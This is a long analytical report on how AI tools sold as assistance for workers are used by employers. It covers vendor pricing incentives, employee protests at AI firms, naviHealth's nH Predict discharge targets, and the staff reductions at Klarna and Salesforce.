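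The 15 per cent gain depends on whom the company employs. A call centre with mostly experienced agents might gain almost nothing, while one that constantly trains beginners could gain much more. High turnover also makes it easy for a centre to shrink without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 60 per cent of agents leave each year. At that rate, a centre with 100 agents could shrink by 13 in under three months by not replacing those who leave.

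Finally, the formula assumes that an agent handles every contact. If the employer lets the software answer 30 per cent of them alone, it needs 75 agents in the most favourable case instead of 107, unless the extra saving brings in still more customers. Developers can influence this share more directly than any other number in the calculation, because they decide whether the product can send a reply without an agent.

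### When more people have the skill

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise is valuable partly because few people have it, so a tool that gives a capability to more workers tends to make it less scarce. Gans therefore sees a paradox in asking a technology to expand workers' capabilities and also make those capabilities more valuable. Education makes literacy less scarce, just as expertise-leveling technology makes technicians' skills less scarce. People who could read did very well when few others could, and universal schooling ended their advantage, yet nobody calls schooling bad for workers.

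Acemoglu and colleagues have a good answer to the charge of paradox. They classify expertise-leveling technology as ambiguous because they hold that expertise must be scarce to be valuable. A capability can also gain value as it spreads if demand for it grows faster than supply. The United States had 246,000 data scientists in 2024, with median earnings of $113,000, in an occupation whose name dates only from 2008. Acemoglu and colleagues could accept that schooling lowered the earnings of the few who could already read and still favour it, since they say a technology can be desirable without being pro-worker.

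However, if "pro-worker" means good for the value of existing skills, a developer could fail the test by helping millions of beginners. The call-centre assistant might well fail it. A developer who cares about beginners has no obvious reason to accept that result, and "pro-worker" is a misleading name for a standard that can favour workers who already have the skills over those still learning them.

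Gans's other objection, that people are bad at predicting what a technology will do, is harder to answer. His example is an AI tool for teachers that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. It might help experienced teachers do more sophisticated work, or let less skilled people teach well enough to compete with them. Acemoglu and colleagues write only that schools "might" want to hire more teachers. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds the example of cash machines. People expected them to eliminate bank tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

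This would be a case of high *e* in the formula above. The post takes it as a reason for governments not to steer technology, but it is at least as good a reason to pay attention to employers. The machine dispensed cash whatever happened to the tellers, and the banks decided to open branches. Some effects of a product are also predictable even when the final number of jobs is uncertain. For example, installing cables with a robot takes fewer electricians per building than installing them with the help of a cable stripper.

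*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, would judge that robot by its effect on society as a whole. If fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others can do other work, and the country produces more. This may well be true, but it gives little guidance to a developer who promised to help electricians install cable.

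### One worker's automation, another's opportunity

*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that even tools that plainly automate a task can help workers. It models a job with two tasks that are needed in equal amounts to make the product. The first takes a scarce skill, but anyone can do the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three workers have two hours each and could earn 0.6 elsewhere in that time. Only one has the skill to do both tasks. That worker produces 1 and earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on bargaining, while the other two work elsewhere for 0.6 each. If AI takes over the first task, all three can spend their two hours on the second. Each would then produce 2, but suppose that splitting the tasks wastes 40 per cent of this and that the AI costs 30 per cent of what remains. That leaves 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84 per worker. If workers receive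 all of it, the two unskilled workers gain 0.24 each, while the most the skilled worker can earn falls from 1 to 0.84. Total earnings rise from at most 2.2 to 2.52.

If the skilled worker were the only one available, the same AI could only lower labour's maximum earnings. Agrawal and colleagues add that the option of using AI can weaken skilled workers' bargaining position even if an employer never adopts it.

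Taxis are their main real-world example. London drivers used to study the city's streets for three to four years, and now anyone with a phone can find the way. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but millions of other people could drive for Uber or Lyft. Acemoglu and colleagues accept these facts but decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker. In their figures, the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 per cent of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55 per cent in 2018. The two groups of economists mostly disagree about whose earnings should count.

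Goldfarb, Gans and Agarwal also use the word "automation" differently from Acemoglu and colleagues. In *Automation versus augmentation*, they describe the call-centre assistant as automation because it does what skilled people already do, even though it supports agents and helps the weakest most. By Acemoglu and colleagues' definition, the assistant automates only if it takes over tasks that agents used to perform. A developer's promise to "augment, not automate" therefore means different things depending on which definition the listener uses.

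The best reply to Agrawal and colleagues is that their unskilled workers gain only because the second task still needs a person. Navigation software let people who didn't know the streets become taxi drivers, but only while cars need drivers, and driverless taxis are already spreading across American cities. In a related model by Gans and Goldfarb, workers put the time that automation saves into their remaining tasks, which can raise labour income, but again only if automation is partial. Workers' gains also depend on how much employers compete for staff. In the example above, an employer with few competitors could pay each worker 0.6 and keep the other 0.24.

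*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that automation that keeps an expert's job intact can eliminate the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. A hospital might buy dictation software that leaves its doctors in full charge of their notes, and then stop employing typists. The doctors would truthfully report that the software assists them, so a developer who judged it only by its effect on users would miss the typists' lost jobs.

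### What a developer can know before the sale

The employer decides how to use a tool, but the tool's design limits the options and makes some much cheaper than others. These limits matter most when a product removes the need for a skill, as the Automator does, because even a well-meaning airline would struggle to keep paying for training that its competitors had dropped.

The vendor of a call-centre assistant can learn a lot about these limits. Its engineers can test how many contacts the software resolves without an agent. They know what it records about each person and whether an administrator can turn on automatic replies. The vendor can run a pilot with the customer's own staff to measure the gain in output, preferably with separate results for beginners and veterans, because an average would hide the difference between them. It can also ask how many agents leave each year, who pays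 for each contact and how long customers wait. It could then estimate a range of staffing outcomes like those in the table above.

The vendor can't reduce the range to one number, because even the employer may not know how many more customers will call once the queue is shorter. A new manager may also drop the plan the old one described to the salesperson. Effects on pay are no easier to foresee. Gans argues that they depend on how employers redesign jobs around the software, so economists have to measure them afterwards and cannot infer them from the tasks AI can do. By then the vendor will have signed the contract, and it will learn how many agents are left and what they earn mainly if the employer chooses to tell it.

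## Why do the people who build a tool lose their say over its use?

An AI assistant for call-centre workers changes hands twice before an employer decides how many of those workers to keep. The engineers hand it to their company's managers and salespeople, who set the price and choose the customers. The company then supplies it to the employer under a contract that covers very little of what happens during the working day.

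### What the vendor earns when a customer cuts staff

Customer-service software companies have traditionally charged a monthly fee for each human agent who uses the product. Intercom, a San Francisco vendor, departed from this in 2023 with Fin, an AI agent that answers customers itself. Intercom charged 99 cents for each problem Fin resolved, as Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes. Under this kind of pricing, the employer pays only when the software resolves an issue "without human involvement", according to Fin's *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison*.

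Intercom also sells tools for human agents. *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained* (2026), a guide by its competitor My AskAI, lists an "Advanced" seat at $85 a month with annual billing, plus $29 for Copilot, which assists the human agent. The guide took these figures from Intercom's price pages in June 2026. Intercom's *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison* still lists Fin at 99 cents, and puts Zendesk at $55 to $115 per agent per month, plus roughly $1.20 to $2.00 for each problem the software resolves.

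Suppose a call centre has 100 agents with $85 seats and Copilot, and each agent handles 300 contacts a month. The staffing figures are invented, and a large customer would probably negotiate a discount.

| What happens | Seats and Copilot | Fin | Vendor's monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents handle all 30,000 contacts | $11,400 | $0 | $11,400 |
| Copilot makes agents 25 per cent faster, and 80 handle everything | $9,120 | $0 | $9,120 |
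| 80 agents work at the old speed, and Fin resolves 6,000 contacts alone | $9,120 | $5,940 | $15,060 |

Intercom's revenue from this customer falls by a fifth if the employer cuts 20 jobs because Copilot worked well, but rises by 32 per cent if it cuts them because Fin took over the agents' contacts. Intercom loses $114 a month for each agent who leaves, and recovers that once Fin resolves about 115 of the 300 contacts the agent used to handle. The employer also saves money, unless an agent costs it less than $183 a month.

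At these prices, Intercom earns about ten cents for assisting with a contact and 99 cents for resolving one without an agent. An engineer who raises Fin's share of the 30,000 contacts by one percentage point brings in another $297 a month from this customer alone, while one who improves Copilot's drafts brings in nothing more until the employer renews or buys more seats. Managers probably notice this when they decide what to build next.

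*Outcome-Based Pricing Shrinks Support Teams*, by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that charging per resolution gives Intercom an interest in smaller support teams. This pricing also lets the company compete for money that employers used to spend on wages and outsourcing. But this argument and the calculation above are both inferences from prices, and neither shows that Intercom's engineers built anything differently. The revenue also isn't all profit, since Fin costs money to run.

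A vendor that charges per seat benefits when its customers keep their staff, but its revenue gives it no reason to care how they treat them. It collects $114 per seat whether agents write their own replies or accept every suggestion because they fear a supervisor. A vendor that charges per resolution has to count the contacts its software handles alone, so it knows more than a per-seat vendor about how far the software is replacing staff, although it also earns more as that count rises.

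Buyers also influence the choice of pricing. In a survey from the first half of 2026, 43 per cent preferred to pay for usage and 27 per cent for outcomes. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Are Outcome-Based and Hybrid AI Pricing Models Rewriting the Vendor Playbook?*, warns that buyers may immediately rule out vendors that charge only per seat. Pure outcome pricing is still uncommon, though. Sista AI, another vendor, reports that 41 per cent of AI vendors combine a base fee with charges for usage or outcomes.

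### What protest achieved at Google and Axon

Engineers who dislike what their managers sell can protest, and in 2018 this worked at Google. The company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees protested as soon as the contract became public in March (The Intercept, 2019). Fortune (2018) reported that over 3,000 signed a petition and about a dozen were resigning. Google defended the tool as assistive, saying it flagged images "for human review". It later decided not to renew the contract and published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

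Google removed that pledge in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). In spring 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Around a thousand employees eventually signed an open letter against the deal, but in early May Google was still defending it. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that staff had less influence than before because layoffs had weakened their position and Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists they used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had accepted similar terms.

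OpenAI's critics won slightly larger concessions. After staff dissent, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott, chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the company's Pentagon deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police, had a 12-member outside ethics board as a formal channel for objections. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools. It hadn't consulted the board, and nine members resigned.

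Axon then halted the project, PBS reported. But The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that the company was still exploring the idea a year later. Axon had bought a drone maker and replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executives. The board's success on facial recognition lasted longer, from 2019 until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras with that feature. The board's former chair told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting. Axon's chief executive called the trial early-stage research, not a product launch.

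The board's members had always known that they were "advisory only". Their advice counted only while management chose to follow it, which it did for several years on facial recognition. But the disputes at Google and Axon both concerned weapons and surveillance of the public, and nobody at either company resigned because a customer had used an assistant to cut jobs.

### When the developer is also the employer

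Staff at AI companies have recently begun to object to AI in their own workplaces. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to train AI agents to use computers. In an internal memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), the company told staff they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work". In another memo, quoted by Platformer, Meta's chief technology officer looked forward to agents that would "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed it.

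The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) describes flyers in several US offices that called the tracking programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap it. In June Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, which the protesters considered far too little. Meta suspended the programme later that month, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the suspension was still in force in September, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. The protest may have made it easier for Meta to order the suspension, but by itself it had won only the 30-minute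 pause.

Meta had also planned to shrink many teams by as much as 60 per cent and give their work to AI agents, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). On 19 May Mark Zuckerberg cancelled a second round of cuts, hours before the first eliminated about 8,000 jobs. Reuters couldn't establish why. Meta's data showed that the agents were producing far more code but few more features, so disappointment with the technology is at least as likely an explanation as protest.

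Amazon employees asked for a more lasting say over AI in an open letter published by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice in November 2025. They wanted working groups of non-managers to have "significant ownership" over whether and how their departments use AI, and over whether AI-related layoffs go ahead. The letter received 1,235 signatures from a workforce of about 1.53 million (Fortune, 2025), or fewer than one employee in a thousand. Amazon responded by defending its AI investments, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment*.

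If employees of AI developers struggle to influence how their own company uses AI on them, they are unlikely to have much influence over how a customer uses it.

### What the contract leaves to the employer

Even when a vendor's engineers and managers agree that a tool should assist people, they have to hand it to a customer. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained that nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so someone needs the right to decide everything the contract leaves unspecified. Economists call such rights residual control rights, and in Grossman and Hart's theory, owning an asset means holding them.

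A contract for a call-centre assistant might fix the price, the number of seats and a list of forbidden uses, but it is unlikely to cover what a supervisor may do about a worker who ignores the assistant's suggestions. The vendor owns the software, so it makes the decisions about the software that the contract leaves open, such as whether to add an automatic mode. The employer owns the work process, including the shifts, the targets and the relationship with customers, so it makes the open decisions about that process, such as whether a suggestion counts as advice or an order.

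Google's contract with the Pentagon is an example of a buyer getting the right to decide how a tool is used in writing. The contract states that Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, which may use the models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage". An ordinary employer has similar freedom, without negotiating for it, over any use that the contract and the vendor's usage policy don't address.

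Residual control can also affect what a vendor builds. Suppose a training mode would cost a vendor $100,000 to build and would be worth $150,000 to a call centre, provided that agents get paid time to use it. The call centre will decide about the paid time only after the mode exists. If the two sides then bargain and split the $150,000 equally, the vendor receives $75,000 and loses $25,000 overall. A vendor that expects this won't build the mode, even though it would be worth more than it cost. A vendor with hundreds of customers can spread the cost, so the problem should be worst for features that only one employer needs.

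This argument is theoretical, and this report does not test its prediction about vendors of AI tools. There is much less doubt that employers decide matters the contract leaves out. The vendor could add terms to the contract, but it would then have to check whether the supervisor followed them.

### Buyers, rivals and middlemen

The person who buys a workplace tool is seldom the person who uses it, so a vendor that wants to keep its contract has to please managers first. For example, the machinists' complaints led to new downtime categories but no change to the surveillance. Axon's ethics board tried to correct a similar imbalance by insisting that the company's ultimate customer should be the community, not the police. Axon set up a community advisory group in response, but the police were still the buyers of its cameras. Case studies support this explanation well enough, though they don't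 show how often vendors ignore users.

Managers may also want to replace workers for reasons other than efficiency. Acemoglu and colleagues point to workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Economists call the difference a rent. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and could earn $25 in another job, and a machine does the same work for $35. The employer saves $5 an hour by switching to the machine, but the worker loses $15 by taking the other job, so together they are $10 worse off. The same happens whenever the machine costs more than the worker could earn elsewhere but less than the worker's current wage. An employer can therefore profit from automation that makes the economy less productive.

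Some evidence supports this. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo which found that firms target automation at tasks with high rents, and that this hurts workers' earnings. The finding concerns automation in general, and it seems more relevant to well-paid specialists than to call centre agents, whose high turnover suggests that many have little to lose by leaving. The economists also raise the possibility that managers in conflict with a union automate to depend less on its members, which resembles Noble's account of General Electric.

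If buyers prefer automation, developers have a reason to supply it. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the leading AI firms already have the skills and sales channels for automation software, and that start-ups may find it most profitable to build on those firms' platforms and sell to them. This is the least supported part of their argument, because they rely on anecdotes and acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes into automation. They also expect the market to partly correct itself if assistive tools prove profitable.

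A vendor that refuses to supply a feature may lose the sale to a rival, much as Wiener feared that someone else would soon suggest the methods he withheld. When Axon's facial-recognition trial began, three Ontario police forces were already using technology from a rival, Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. This is good evidence that rivals fill such gaps, but not that Idemia's sales changed Axon's mind. The threat of losing sales should be weaker where few companies can supply a comparable product or where switching is expensive.

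Integrators make refusal even harder because they can hide how a tool is used, and a developer can't object to a use it doesn't know about. Nobody appears to have counted how often integrators hide a switch from assisting workers to replacing them. A customer's secrecy can have the same effect without a middleman. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that colleagues wondered whether the military would use their systems in ways they couldn't see or verify.

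### How assisted work can train a replacement

An assistive tool can collect the data used to train its replacement. When a customer service agent edits a suggested reply, the software can save the customer's message, the draft and the corrected version. Engineers can train the next model on thousands of these corrections, and the agents who correct drafts most carefully help it improve the most. Engineers can then measure how often agents still change the new model's drafts. Once agents hardly ever change replies about delivery dates, for example, the employer has a good argument for sending those replies without an agent's review.

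Companies want records of skilled work, such as the best agents' chats used to build the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Meta openly stated the purpose of its tracking in its memo. TechSpot reports that Meta employees worried about training systems that could replace them. It also reports that favourable responses in a company survey fell from 74 to 55 per cent, during a period that included the layoffs. Acemoglu and colleagues write that few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them.

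Employers can also keep workers' records after the jobs end. *AI Oligarchs Are STEALING & SELLING Your Private Work Data* (Status Coup News, 2026), from an openly partisan source, covers a dispute at Spirit Airlines, whose workers had lost their jobs. The flight attendants' union says the airline wants to sell AI companies its employees' data, including emails about medical problems and family emergencies. The union is demanding safeguards in bankruptcy court.

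Grossman and Hart discussed a similar asset, the insurance customer list, which sometimes belongs to the agent and sometimes to the company. Whoever owns the list decides what happens to it when the agent and the company stop working together. A call-centre agent usually owns neither the customer list nor the record of how to answer customers, so the employer and the vendor decide between themselves who may train on that record.

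Still, the evidence mostly shows that companies collect these records, and it is an inference that this leads to lost jobs. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any models on its employees' data. The same corrections could also make the assistant more helpful to employees, since a model needs good examples both to write a useful draft and to send one by itself.

### Developers who set out to automate

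Some developers do not intend their tools to assist workers in the first place. Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* describes Decagon, which makes AI agents for customer service, as "selling labor replacement first". Decagon charges nothing when its software passes a customer on to a person. OpenAI's charter centres on the goal of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An employer that replaces its staff with such a system is doing more or less what the definition describes.

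An individual engineer at such a company may have wanted the tool to be used differently. But that engineer lost the argument inside the company, or never had it, so the customer didn't take away the engineer's say. Meta's plan to hand its teams' work to agents also came from inside the company, from Zuckerberg and his senior managers.

Intercom's intention is less clear, because it sells Copilot to help call centre agents and Fin to answer customers without them. A call centre can buy both and decide how much of the work to leave to people.

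## What have employers done with AI sold as assistance?

Employers have turned AI advice into instructions, used assistive AI to supervise staff, and let AI take over work that people used to do. But the known cases are less clear-cut than the invented call-centre examples. In the best-documented case, the employer and the developer were the same company. In another, the vendor had advertised its software for assessing workers as well as helping them.

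### A predicted discharge date becomes a target

After a stroke or a broken hip, older Americans often spend a few weeks in a nursing home for rehabilitation. Many have Medicare Advantage, a version of the public Medicare programme run by private insurers, and their insurer decides when to stop paying for the stay. naviHealth, a company that manages this care for several insurers, uses software called nH Predict to estimate each patient's length of stay and discharge date. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, including how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software bases its estimate on similar people in a database of six million past patients.

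naviHealth calls nH Predict "a guide" for telling families and nursing homes what care a patient may need. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated how the company used it, in articles collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They obtained internal documents that gave case managers (their name for the coordinators) a target. In 2022 the total time a manager's patients spent in nursing homes had to stay within 3 per cent of the total predicted. In 2023 naviHealth lowered this to under 1 per cent.

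A margin of 1 per cent leaves very little room. One case manager had 27 patients, and the software predicted a stay of 17 days for one of them. If it had predicted the same for all 27, their nursing home stays would total 459 days, and the manager could exceed that by about four and a half days. One patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would exceed that allowance, unless others went home early. However, the 2023 target may not have tightened the limit as much as it appears to, because it counted patients who left early, such as those who had to return to hospital, and the 2022 document doesn't mention them.

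Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline. naviHealth fired one of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, for missing her performance goals, which included the target, and for filing paperwork late. Others said that when staff kept requesting longer stays, managers asked whether they needed retraining. Several thought the predictions were useful and objected only to how the company applied them. The company's approach resembles that of the invented employer who left the suggestion box alone and started scoring people on how often they followed it.

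UnitedHealth Group, which owns both naviHealth and the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer, denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care or rewards staff for doing so. It told the reporters that the 1 per cent target was one of several measures, that it was based on company-wide data, and that supervisors didn't apply it to individual patients. The company's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps coordinators plan a safe discharge and schedule their reviews of each patient. It says that coordinators can approve care, but only a physician can deny it, after looking at the individual case and "without relying on nH Predict".

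A physician could sign every denial even if the prediction determines the outcome of many of them. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians. The coordinators assemble the records and decide whether to argue for more time, and the company told them to schedule their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. So a physician who never opens the nH Predict report may still see a case only because its predicted date has arrived, with a file from a coordinator who has a target to meet.

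Some evidence also suggests that physicians didn't always read the file. In 2021 coordinators complained that one physician kept overruling their recommendations to continue care. According to Ross and Herman, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of this complaint and that it trains physicians to read everything. If the complaint was accurate, the physician was rubber-stamping the predicted date and overruling the human recommendation.

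### Who changed the use of nH Predict?

Former staff blamed UnitedHealth, which bought naviHealth in May 2020 for $2.5 billion, for changing how nH Predict was used. One case manager said the tool had helped staff anticipate the length of a patient's stay, but after the purchase they had to meet its predicted date "or there's consequences".

But even before the purchase, predictions had sometimes served as deadlines. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a separate company that had hired naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, though she couldn't yet dress herself. A naviHealth physician had cited the estimate to argue that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three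 weeks of care.

The developer also originally intended the tool for more than guidance. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth after buying a small firm for its algorithm, offered insurers a deal: naviHealth would manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital and share in any savings. Scully sold the company in 2015. When the reporters asked him about the denials, he defended the tool as he had known it and added, "I have no idea what United's doing."

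Scully lost his say over nH Predict by selling naviHealth. naviHealth both built the tool and employed the coordinators, so the reported change happened within one company, under a new parent. The case is good evidence that a performance target can make employees treat a prediction almost as an order, but much weaker evidence that customers defy the wishes of independent vendors.

### What the courts have and haven't decided

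Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. Their claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's insurance documents state that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care, and the patients allege that the nH Predict software made them instead. The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who decides, so the patients could win even if nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

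The court has not found that UnitedHealth broke this promise. The opinion repeats the plaintiffs' allegations, which a judge has to assume are true at that stage.

The most useful evidence may not be available yet. An *Order* (2026) issued on 9 March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about the goals of nH Predict's developers, including whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators since November 2017, and of what it expected to save on this kind of care by buying naviHealth. It does not have to produce the source code. These records could show what the developers intended and whether managers later used the tool differently, which outsiders can seldom establish about any workplace tool.

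The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't show that the software caused the increase, because UnitedHealth acquired it together with naviHealth's staff and procedures, and any of these could have raised the rate.

On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts. Georgetown Law's list of the main filings up to 18 September shows no ruling on the merits or on whether the patients can sue as a class.

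Social media posts have claimed that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. Potter explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the figure comes from the lawsuit, in which patients allege that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People are presumably more likely to appeal a denial that looks wrong, so the error rate among the other denials could be far lower. High reversal rates are also common in Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that in 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval of treatment, and that more than 80 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, whatever software the insurer used.

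### Live help that also keeps score

Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes two functions of the software used by the Indian call-centre agents mentioned earlier. One used keywords in calls and chats to identify the customer's likely problem and suggest a solution. The other used tone of voice, volume and keywords to assess emotion, then warned agents that a conversation was becoming emotionally charged or told them to speak more quietly or slow down.

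Some employers counted the software's scores in agents' performance evaluations, while others used them only for coaching. The scores included a prediction of how each customer would rate the call. In coaching, agents could ignore an alert that made no sense in context. For instance, an agent who speaks loudly because the customer is hard of hearing can disregard advice to lower their voice. When the alert counts towards an evaluation, the agent has to hope that a manager will ask why it appeared. The researchers found that this context was often missing from evaluations, which made them more arbitrary, although managers had probably wanted to make them more rigorous.

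The vendor marketed the tool as offering "real-time coaching, performance assessment, and task augmentation", so it was selling supervision and assistance together. An employer that bought the tool to assess staff was using it as advertised.

The fieldwork supports the narrower conclusion that similar software led to quite different jobs depending on the employer's rules. Agents whose employers let them overrule the prompts felt more in control of the service they gave. But the findings come from the workers' own accounts, and their managers might have described the same scores differently. The companies could also have differed in other ways, such as pay or pressure from clients, that affected how agents felt about the software.

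Partnership on AI also spoke to workers in sub-Saharan Africa who label images used to train AI. Their employer had asked them to test new software that drew part of each outline for them. The employer exempted them from their colleagues' strict targets for speed and quality but still let them earn bonuses. They had time to notice the software's mistakes and suggest improvements. Most preferred working with it, although correcting its mistakes could take longer than doing the task by hand. If the employer had held them to the usual targets, they would have had good reason to hide how long the corrections took.

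### Klarna's 700 agents

Cases of replacement are easier to find, because some companies announce them. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna reported on the first month of a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models. The company said the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year.

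Klarna's AI assistant helped customers, but from the start it replaced customer service agents rather than assisting them. OpenAI doesn't seem to have objected, and its chief operating officer praised the project in Klarna's announcement.

Klarna's figure of 700 converts chats into staff and is not a count of people who lost their jobs. It also depends on assumptions that are hard to reconstruct. Human agents handling 2.3 million chats one at a time, at 11 minutes each, would have needed about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 people. Klarna's much lower figure could make sense if agents dealt with several chats at once, if the 11 minutes included waiting, or if many of the chats were too trivial to have reached a person before. Klarna got most of its agents through outsourcing companies, so when it needed fewer, the cuts fell on those companies, which could move some of the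 agents to other clients.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible shifts, and promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. The retreat from AI that many reports described was small at most, since the recruitment began as a pilot and the software kept taking on more work. In November 2025 Klarna said the software was doing the work of 853 human agents.

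### Salesforce and the problem of cause

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a product that lets companies build AI agents to answer customers, and uses it for its own support. In July 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI augments people and that he wasn't sure it replaces them. Within about two months he told a podcast that Salesforce had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed "less heads".

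Salesforce gave a gentler explanation, saying that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, that the company no longer needed to fill vacant support engineer posts, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into areas such as sales and professional services. Even if this is true, the transfers account for only hundreds of the 4,000 posts. Salesforce must have closed the rest in some other way, and its statement doesn't include how many people left voluntarily.

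Both companies had reasons to credit AI for their staff reductions. Salesforce was advertising a product to customers who might want similar savings. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, and needing fewer people because of technology sounds better to investors than having hired too many. Klarna had also stopped almost all hiring, so its workforce would have shrunk as people left even without AI. AI probably did reduce the need for support staff at both companies, given how many conversations it handled, but neither company has published the figures on demand, turnover and outsourcing that would show how much of the reduction it explains.

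A reversed job cut can be more informative than the original cut, because the employer has to explain what it got wrong. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would eliminate 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that the jobs hadn't been redundant. It had decided to replace people based on a forecast of demand (*v* in the first example of this kind), and the forecast was wrong, though the bot may have worked exactly as its developer intended.

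### What Anthropic counts as automation

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports with broader figures on business use of AI than individual cases can provide. The September 2025 report classed 77 per cent of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat product.

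To get these figures, Anthropic has a model sort samples of transcripts by how the user and Claude share the work. Two patterns count as automation. In "directive" use, the user hands Claude a complete task with little further discussion, and in a "feedback loop" the user mostly passes back results, such as error messages, until the task is done. In the other three patterns, which count as augmentation, the user refines work together with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check work the user has already done.

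Use of the chat product has since moved slightly towards augmentation. In the January 2026 report, which drew on conversations from November 2025, augmentation made up 52 per cent of Claude.ai use and automation 45 per cent, while API use remained mostly automated. The March 2026 report found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to work through a task with it step by step and less likely to hand over the whole task. Experienced users may have learned when Claude needs help, or people who enjoy working that way may be more likely to keep using it.

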